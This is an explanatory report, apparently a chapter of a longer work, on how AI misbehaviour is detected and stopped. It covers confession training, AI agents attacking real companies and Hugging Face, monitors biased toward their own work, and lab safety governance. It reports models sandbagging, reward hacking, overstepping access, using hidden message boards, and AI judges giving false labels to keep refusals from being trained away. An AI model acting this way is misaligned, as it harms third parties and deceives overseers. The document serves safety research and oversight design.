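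The incentive to confess depends on keeping the reward for confession separate from the reward for the task. OpenAI does this, which in Tirole's terms reduces the value of silence to zero. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for any confession it accepts, and accepts 90 per cent of true admissions and 50 per cent of false denials. Admitting a hack then earns 0.9 on average and denying it earns 0.5. If the model also had to give back the 1 point it got from a successful hack, admitting the hack would earn −0.1 on average, and lying would earn more.

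The same separation does not reduce the motive to hack. In the programming example, the trick earns 0.5 and an honest attempt earns 0.1. If the model expects 0.9 for a truthful report in either case, the totals are 1.4 and 1.0, so the trick still earns 0.4 more. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", and Barak and colleagues likewise describe them as a way to report misalignment after the fact.

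In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence. A weaker model that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at noticing failures. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the trained model admitted nearly all of its failures.

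Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the chance that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess at 4.4 per cent. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, so the figure alone doesn't show how often the model confessed after breaking an instruction. It would be 4.4 per cent if the model broke instructions in 44 per cent of its answers and failed to confess in a tenth of those cases, or if it broke them in 8.8 per cent and failed to confess in half.

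Most of the missed cases involved genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A reward for honesty can't make a model report what it hasn't detected. The model may also not report things nobody asked about.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. The main exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model admitted giving wrong answers but often left out its reason, which was to avoid a high score that would have prevented its deployment.

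Models can also learn to exploit a reward for honesty. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding excessive disclaimers to its work to earn such a reward. The correction came from staff who wanted honest answers and were able to undo the training. They discarded three days of it and changed the tasks. OpenAI's method guards against such exploitation to some extent, because the grader also scores how accurately the model assesses each instruction.

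### Changing course without mentioning why

Models can also abandon a wrong course without reporting what was wrong. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this using *prefills*, text that researchers insert into a conversation as if the model had written it.

They first asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer and let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from someone else. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 depended on where the text went:

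| Where researchers inserted the text | Returned to its usual answer but didn't identify the insertion | Identified the insertion but followed it anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the model's reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| At the start of its answer | 12% | 28% |
| In an earlier reply | 28% | 4% |

Across models and types of insertion, a model's ability to identify inserted text barely correlated (0.08) with how often it resisted the text. The two also had different causes. A mismatch in writing style mainly helped models identify an insertion, while a mismatch with their usual preference mainly made them return to that preference.

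In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced a reply in an ordinary conversation and asked models to continue. The models almost never pointed out the replacement, although several could identify it when asked.

These results suggest that a model can correct its course without identifying what pushed it off course, just as a shopper with firm habits might leave the $19.99 lamp on the shelf without thinking about the price. But a preference for indie games is very different from a harmful plan. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose harmless questions, since a model might refuse to continue a harmful text simply because it is harmful.

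### Real targets in Anthropic's evaluations

In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find information hidden on a fictional target's systems. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it available. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents Anthropic found. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth.

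Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The company shared its name with the fictional target, and the model assumed that it was part of the exercise, so it could recognise that the system was real without recognising that attacking it was wrong. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In the original runs it had missed this important part of what was wrong, though it had also hardly tried to check.

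Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that what it was planning would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the systems were real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that the systems might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it took unauthorised actions about 45 per cent of the time with or without them. When told explicitly that it was dealing with the public internet, the model dropped the original plan in every replay, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

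Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch also helped, but the effect wore off quickly. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that it carried on partly because it had already been doing so.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, did stop by itself after recognising a real company. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

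Anthropic then added instructions that let this model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In every replay that began when its original target went offline, the model quit within four turns. The offer may have worked by giving the model more control, because it could now end the task, or by changing its motive, because it would not be penalised for quitting.

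An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have lacked control in a more literal sense. Anthropic reports that in the fourth incident the model attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task, though Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others. If the model was trying to stop because it had noticed a problem, being able to abort might have prevented the attack.

### What a self-report proves

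Much of this evidence consists of *self-reports*, which are a model's statements about what it did or intends to do. The model makes them either when asked or in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. A statement such as "this is cheating" could reflect what guided the model as it acted or a judgment it formed afterwards, or it could be a phrase the model learned to produce in training.

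Timing helps to tell these apart. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't read its colleague's designs before it opened the file, so it can't have formed that judgment afterwards. METR's evidence on o3 is more mixed. OpenAI searched the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's queries for signs of reward hacking, and METR's staff confirmed that the examples OpenAI flagged contained plans to hack. This shows that o3 planned its hacks, but not that it considered them wrong at the time. o3 gave its ten "no" answers after producing the plan, when it could read it like any other text.

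A model's judgment outside a task can differ greatly from the one it acts on during the task. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly called such evidence real at only about 1 per cent of its steps.

Trained habits can distort self-reports too. When Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 records of programming work, it denied authorship of nearly all of them, including most of the successful work that was its own. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it had been biased in treating signs of a simulation as decisive and explaining away signs of reality. Every answer at least partly admitted bias. The model may have recognised the bias, but a model inclined to agree with criticism would have answered the same way. Asking the same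 question about sound reasoning would help to distinguish these explanations. Barak and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their model seldom confessed to things it hadn't done, so it wasn't simply confessing every time.

A model's answers can also depend on who it thinks will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of answers to ordinary questions, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent.

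Statements of intention have a similar problem. Anthropic's internal research model was asked what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real, and in 225 of 300 answers it said it would not proceed. In 210 of those 225 cases it then continued the task, usually arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it did.

In July, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning so often referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

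Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by changing what a model believes and watching what it does, as Højmark and colleagues did with the promise and Anthropic did with its replays. These methods also have weaknesses. For example, when a replay begins halfway through an attack, the model may continue partly because of what it has already done. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state and found hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

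How much these doubts matter depends on how the self-report is used. An accurate confession can help someone stop a cheating model, even if the confession is an afterthought or a trained phrase. But it is poor evidence that the model's awareness will change its actions, which is what someone needs to know before leaving the model unsupervised. False self-reports can also mislead whoever is monitoring the model. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, they failed to flag the attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as only a simulation.

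## AI monitors: from a flagged action to a stopped one

A *monitor* is a model or program that reads another system's actions or reasoning and flags problems. A false self-report can mislead it, but even when it judges correctly, it only detects the problem. Depending on how developers set it up, its flag might only be logged, or it might send the action to someone for review, pause the whole run, or block the action before it happens. Unless the pause or block is automatic, someone still has to receive the flag, understand it, and be willing and able to act on it.

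### Monitors that judge their own work

AI coding agents often review code they have just written, and the easiest way to get such a review is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this makes the review more lenient. They tested ten models (the paper names eleven) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In some tests, a model rated an action presented in a fresh conversation as something a user had pasted in. In others, the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own work, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in the next one.

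In one experiment, models wrote patches for software bugs and rated how correct each patch was. The researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked, then computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. A model that rates patches at random scores 0.5, and one that rates every working patch above every broken one scores 1.

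Suppose a model rates three working patches 9, 8 and 6, and three broken ones 5, 3 and 2. There are nine ways to pair a working patch with a broken one, and the working patch has the higher rating in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. If the model raises one broken patch from 5 to 7, that patch is now rated higher than the working patch rated 6. Eight of the nine pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89.

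GPT-5 was worse at telling its working patches from its broken ones when it rated them in the same conversation where it wrote them. Its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the code, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. At 0.89, it ranked the broken patch above the working one in about 11 of every 100 pairs, compared with 1 in a fresh conversation. Its ratings of broken patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. If both had risen equally, developers could have compensated by requiring a higher rating to accept a patch, but a higher threshold can't correct the order of the ratings.

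The researchers also planted comments in code files that appeared to come from the software's maintainers and told models to do something insecure. They kept the patches in which a model had obeyed and asked models whether to approve them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own work as when they saw it in a fresh conversation.

In a simulation where a model could email confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Models' bias toward their own actions didn't appear for every model in every setting. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

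An AI monitor can recognise a fault when it sees the work in a fresh conversation, but the same model judges the fault more leniently when the work is its own. Khullar and colleagues didn't show that any model gained from this leniency, either in reward or by its own standards, and one of their results counts against the idea that the model has a stake in approving its own work. When they told a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch, its average rating typically stayed within half a point of what it gave without being told. A model that wanted to protect its work should have become more lenient. The bias depended mostly on where the action stood in the conversation, and was strongest when the model really had just produced it. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment bias in people, who tend to persist with a failing plan because they started it.

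The remedy is therefore much easier than in Gujarat, where auditors needed different pay. Developers can copy the record into a fresh conversation and ask the model to review it there. But they may not realise they need to, because they often test monitors on fixed examples written by other models or people. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's code even when the conversation presented the code as Claude's own. A developer who relied on that test would expect self-review to work almost perfectly. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so nobody knows how large the bias is when an agent reviews many hours of its own work. The bias may also affect OpenAI's confessions, which a model gives straight after its answer.

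### Monitors that care what the label is for

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, come much closer to showing a motive. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction from its operator, the organisation using it, and asked them to judge whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The refused instructions concerned either experiments meant to distress AI models or a system for surveilling citizens. The correct label was "non-compliant", whether or not the refusals were justified.

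The researchers then varied one sentence about what would happen to the label. In one version, developers would use transcripts with the label "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest judge would be helping to train the refusals away. In the reversed version, the label "compliant" had this use instead. The table gives the share of 90 calls in which each judge returned the wrong label:

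| What the judge read | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct label will discourage refusals | 86% | 74% |
| The wrong label will discourage refusals | 17% | 3% |
| The correct label will discourage refusals, with a stricter definition of compliance | 7% | 7% |
| The correct label will discourage refusals, with an option to decline | 4% | 17% |

The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in every row. Between the first two rows, only what the label would be used for changed, and wrong labels fell by about 70 percentage points for both judges. The judges had noticed the refusals. In one case, Mythos Preview reasoned that the literal answer was "non-compliant", noted that this label would teach future models not to behave this way, and returned "compliant". Like other self-reports, its reasoning alone would be weak evidence, but the experiment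 shows that the label's consequences affected which label the judges chose.

These judges could have declined to answer, which would have been honest and would not have helped train the refusals away. Under the stricter definition, which counted any refusal or delay as non-compliance whatever the reason, 76 per cent of Mythos Preview's answers contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. Missing labels are inconvenient for the developers, but they can see from them that something is wrong, which they can't see from a confident false label. Even with an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the wrong label in 27 per cent of calls.

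Hiding the purpose of the labels helps only partly. When the researchers left out the sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview still mislabelled 28 per cent of the time. In these cases, the judges usually reasoned that a refusal complied with some higher instruction or safety norm. The judges also still had information that they were in a training pipeline and might have inferred what the labels were for.

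Other companies' models made fewer errors with the sentence that most often led Claude to mislabel calls. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1 per cent. But Lynch and colleagues chose the transcripts for behaviour that Claude models often treat as morally important, so other companies' models may be just as partial when they judge other kinds of behaviour.

The researchers also had models fully audit another model before labelling it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs in which the correct one would have trained refusals away, while GPT-5.4 gave it in none. When the consequence was reversed, no auditor gave a wrong label in 30 runs. In one of the ten runs, Opus 4.6 described the refusal accurately but then labelled it "compliant". Anyone reading the description would have learned of the refusal, but a training program that collects only labels would have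 received just the wrong label.

Adding more judges may not help if they share the same values. Lynch and colleagues describe a research agent that sabotages an experiment it objects to, and a judge that doesn't report the sabotage because it shares the objection. They observed sabotage and mislabelling only in separate simulations. Still, two copies of one model are probably even less independent of each other than two managers with the same boss.

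### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face intrusion

An honest flag can also fail because of what people do with it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it show that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

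| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
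| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
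| 19 July | A security tool raised a new alert | Staff began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Staff connected their agents to the intrusion | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running at all |

The June alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and responders had correctly identified the source of the activity. But the evaluation did not stop for good until more than three weeks after the alert.

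The agents could also have raised the alarm. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their task. Among roughly 1,200 agents, outside investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did, though they may have missed some because they relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes overlooked evidence. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused to take part because they thought the activity was unethical, but these agents warned nobody. OpenAI now plans to reward models more widely for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would give agents more of a motive to speak up.

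OpenAI had better monitors, models that read an agent's chain of thought, and used them on many other agents but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring when it made the estimate. Even a day's warning would have helped only if staff had responded to it better than they did to the June alert.

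### Authority, motive or understanding

Responders evidently could act when they thought a problem was serious. They took a service offline on the day of the July 5 alert, and began stopping evaluations on the day of the July 19 alert. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention anyone asking for a stop in June and being refused. Still, the staff who saw the June alert may have lacked the authority to stop the evaluation. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that it need not stop, which could mean that someone else had the final say. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is building tools that let responders stop evaluations quickly and conclusively. This suggests that responders' powers were probably unclear in June, and that stopping may have been technically awkward.

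Lack of motive is harder to judge. A stop delays work, and whoever orders one for a harmless alert may have to justify it afterwards. OpenAI also restarted its cybersecurity evaluations two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal service, which could mean it was in a hurry or thought the repairs were good enough. After the incident, it accepted much greater disruption. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its work and delayed its next model, Astra. But by then the break-in was public and state attorneys general were asking questions, so this is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities in June.

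The most directly supported explanation is that people didn't understand what the alerts meant. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. An evaluation of hacking skills is also likely to trigger alerts about hacking, so once staff had traced the June alert to such an evaluation, they may have considered it explained, even though an alert's source doesn't establish whether the behaviour behind it is acceptable.

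The July repairs fit this explanation as well. Staff treated the problem mainly as a damaged service with security weaknesses. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, but the agents were still inclined to cheat on hard tasks by whatever means they could find. By 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed, the agents had a new message board. Staff had corrected some of the damage but not the goal distortion.

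Other people in the company did know about the board, however. A team had seen it in use in May, and the June responders had connected it to the evaluation. Either this information didn't reach the leaders in July, or it reached them without its importance being clear. This resembles the long reporting lines in the earlier calculations. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a different problem, since their memo did reach senior officials.

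Almost all of this comes from OpenAI, which may find it more comfortable to admit that it misunderstood than that it was unwilling to stop. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. The notes that on-call staff made on 27 June would be better evidence. They might show that someone wanted a stop but couldn't get one, that someone worried about delaying the results, or that everyone thought models normally behave this way in a hacking test. Failure to understand seems the most likely main cause, with unclear authority making it worse.

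### Pausing by default

OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. Its chain-of-thought monitors now page researchers and security engineers when they flag dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flagged behaviour was acceptable. Staff now have to justify continuing, whereas previously they seem to have had to justify stopping.

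The rule would help under any of the three explanations. It makes clear that responders may end an experiment, and it gives some protection to anyone who pauses one that turns out to be harmless. It also lets responders act before they fully understand what is happening.

A flag can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to pass on the warning + time to decide and stop < time until the harm

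The first of these times matters less if the others are long. On 27 June, OpenAI had two weeks to act, but nobody decided to stop. On 19 July, it had far less time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as system credentials, in OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI now aims to notify responders within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, and they then have another 30 minutes to respond. On that schedule, staff would have paused the agents by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets, if the alert had counted as severe enough and the pause had worked.

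The rule is less certain to have stopped the evaluation in June. Responders might have traced the alert to a hacking test within half an hour and closed it as a false alarm. Like the attendance scheme for nurses in Udaipur, the rule would then have stayed in place but had no practical effect. To avoid this, responders have to ask whether the behaviour was acceptable, not just whether they can explain the alert.

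OpenAI also says staff are "expected" to pause, which leaves some room for discretion. It is working on a system that would end evaluations if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. The more common false alarms are, the more often such a system would interrupt useful work.

### Blocking an action before it runs

Even an automatic pause may come too late if the first harmful action does most of the damage. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews actions that require extra permissions before the agent takes them. The second model either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it. A block works much like the sprinkler in the earlier example.

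Auto-review was not running in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI later tested it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These preliminary experiments couldn't show what the agents would have done after a block. A persistent agent might have looked for another route, as Mythos 5 did in some of Anthropic's replays. If the reviewer asks the user instead of blocking, the outcome again depends on whether a person understands the warning and wants to stop.

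Instructions may prevent some of these actions before a reviewer sees them. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the system prompt (standing instructions) and harness that customers use. The evaluations had deliberately left out many such safeguards to measure what the models could do.

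Pausing or blocking an action still requires a monitor that detects the problem. Testing models can help developers decide what a monitor should look for, but a model that recognizes a possible test may behave differently outside one. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, in which a research agent had to help run an experiment it had objected to, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Other models wrote this less often, though a model can recognize a possible test without mentioning it.

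### Giving one agent the job

When several agents work together, each may notice a problem and leave it for another to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team were copies of the same Claude model.

In the main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if the program missed it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for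 each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

Teams often made much less safe choices than single agents. The share of sepsis cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

The researchers tried several ways to close this gap. Having agents review one another's work usually didn't help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Requiring programmers to take safety concerns to the project manager, who could read the team's files but had no tools for editing them, didn't help either. Nor did making every programmer personally responsible for the whole program's safety, although each was then supposed to fix any problem they saw.

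Results were better when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. This worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document, before dividing up the work, that set out what the whole program had to do to be safe.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether anyone in each run had tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, and how much of that advantage remains after allowing for these differences:

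| | Advantage over an ordinary team | Allowing for testing | Also allowing for discovery | Also allowing for attempted fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 | 18 | 17 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

Testing and discovery account for about 7 of the single agent's 24 points, and attempted fixes for another 13. Ordinary teams therefore did worse partly because they missed problems, but more because nobody tried to fix the ones they found. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious from the start.

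This breakdown is approximate because it relies on correlations between what agents did and how safe their programs were, and because the size of each share can depend on the order in which researchers add the steps. A Claude model did the checking and knew how each run had turned out, so the researchers told it not to reason backwards from the result and to support every finding with a quotation.

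Sharing responsibility failed to close the gap, even though every programmer had instructions to fix safety problems and permission to do so, which looks like motive and control. This is a problem for a simple version of the thesis in which motive and control are sufficient, but the thesis here is only that they are necessary. The result suggests that a duty given to eight agents is weaker than the same duty given to one. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

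In a second programming task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. A safety lead was less dependable here. Neither the lead nor the document helped consistently on its own, but together they brought most models close to the safety of a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did when they had an independent ethics lead, who had authority over the team but was outside its normal chain of command.

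All of these teams consisted of Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently. The agents also shared a goal, so although the safety leads had permission to overrule their colleagues, they never had to overrule one with a conflicting goal.

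## Safety teams inside AI companies

Unlike the safety leads in those teams of AI agents, people who work on safety at AI companies sometimes have colleagues with a conflicting goal, such as releasing a model on time, and those colleagues may outrank them.

### What a safety team can hold

Knowing that a company has a safety team doesn't tell you what the team can do when it finds something wrong. It could have any of these:

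| What the team has | What it can do | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to evidence | See test results, training records and incidents | Nobody asks what it found |
| A voice | Warn the people who decide | They decide before the warning arrives |
| A right to be heard before release | Warn them while they can still wait | They listen and release the model anyway |
| A veto | Stop the release | Executives replace whoever holds the veto |
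| A budget | Pay for staff, tests and computing time | Whoever grants the budget delays or cuts it |

A right to be heard is more useful to a safety team than the ability to comment, because test results may arrive after a model is released. Suppose a test takes six weeks and the company plans to release its model in four. A team that can only comment will deliver its results two weeks after customers start using the model, while a team with a right to be heard can at least make executives decide whether to wait.

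A safety team controls a release only if it can veto it, and the veto is only as secure as the jobs of the people who hold it. A budget lets the team control its own work, and without one it may be unable to run the tests that would justify a warning.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) defines two levels of dangerous ability in fields such as hacking and biology. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision unless the board steps in.

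The same executives fund the safeguards and appoint the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so executives can't easily hide from staff that they overruled the group.

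OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, contains an apparently firmer rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the executives who want to release a model also judge whether its risk is acceptable, because OpenAI refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who decides.

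Anthropic gives outsiders a larger role, though mostly an indirect one. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions about a model's dangers and its release. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from its models and explain why it is going ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by a "marginal risk" argument, which concerns how much risk it adds to the risk other developers already create.

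Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, says the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust has also been able since April to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. It approves the company's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. The Trust can therefore learn of a problem from reviewers whom executives didn't choose alone, and respond through the directors it elects. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

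Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board has authority over its executives. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal governance body to judge the safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) adequate before general release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses risk | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | Staff |
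| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | Executives, with the board and Trust in some cases | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, which the Trust helps to elect | Alphabet's executives and board |
| Who appoints and pays internal assessors | The executives who decide | The company | The company |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises all three arrangements. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− for governance and accountability. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It calls on Anthropic to reverse its February retreat from commitments to pause. Some reviewers say that "detection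 is not prevention" and therefore question the industry's reliance on reading models' reasoning and internal states.

The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, wants governments to "immediately stop" the creation of superhuman, autonomous AI systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, so the institute has little reason to grade generously. But anyone can check its complaint about OpenAI, because OpenAI's own framework describes the override.

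The companies' published positions address some of this. OpenAI relies on its board's power to reverse a bad override. Google DeepMind has an internal governance body, although it isn't necessarily independent of the executives. Anthropic says its commitment to safety hasn't changed, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and stating it doesn't restrict Anthropic as a commitment to pause would, or as the locked savings accounts in the Philippines restricted savers.

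### Superalignment and its computing budget

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a promised budget can be worth little. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date to the effort over four years. In May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

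Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20 per cent. OpenAI described the change as integrating the work more deeply into its other research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Leike still says the company neglected safety in favour of "shiny products".

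The promise was loose enough for both sides to think they were right. If OpenAI had 1,000 chips in July 2023, for example, the promise covered 200. Superalignment might have expected to use 200 chips throughout the four years. OpenAI might have meant 200 chips' worth of work spread over the period, or a small amount at first and most of it in the last year. If the company then grew to 4,000 chips, the full 200 would be only 5 per cent of the total. After ten months, the team could have received far less than it expected without OpenAI having clearly broken the promise.

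The Superalignment team's job was to invent methods of control, and it had no say over releases. Its leaders could see that they lacked resources and wanted to fix this, but other people allocated the chips. A quarterly schedule of chip allocations would have made a shortfall obvious sooner. Giving someone outside the competition for chips the power to enforce that schedule would have helped more.

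### What made the Astra pause possible

Two years later, OpenAI did slow down its most important work for safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had embarrassed the company, and within weeks it also had worrying test results from an unreleased model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had learned | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
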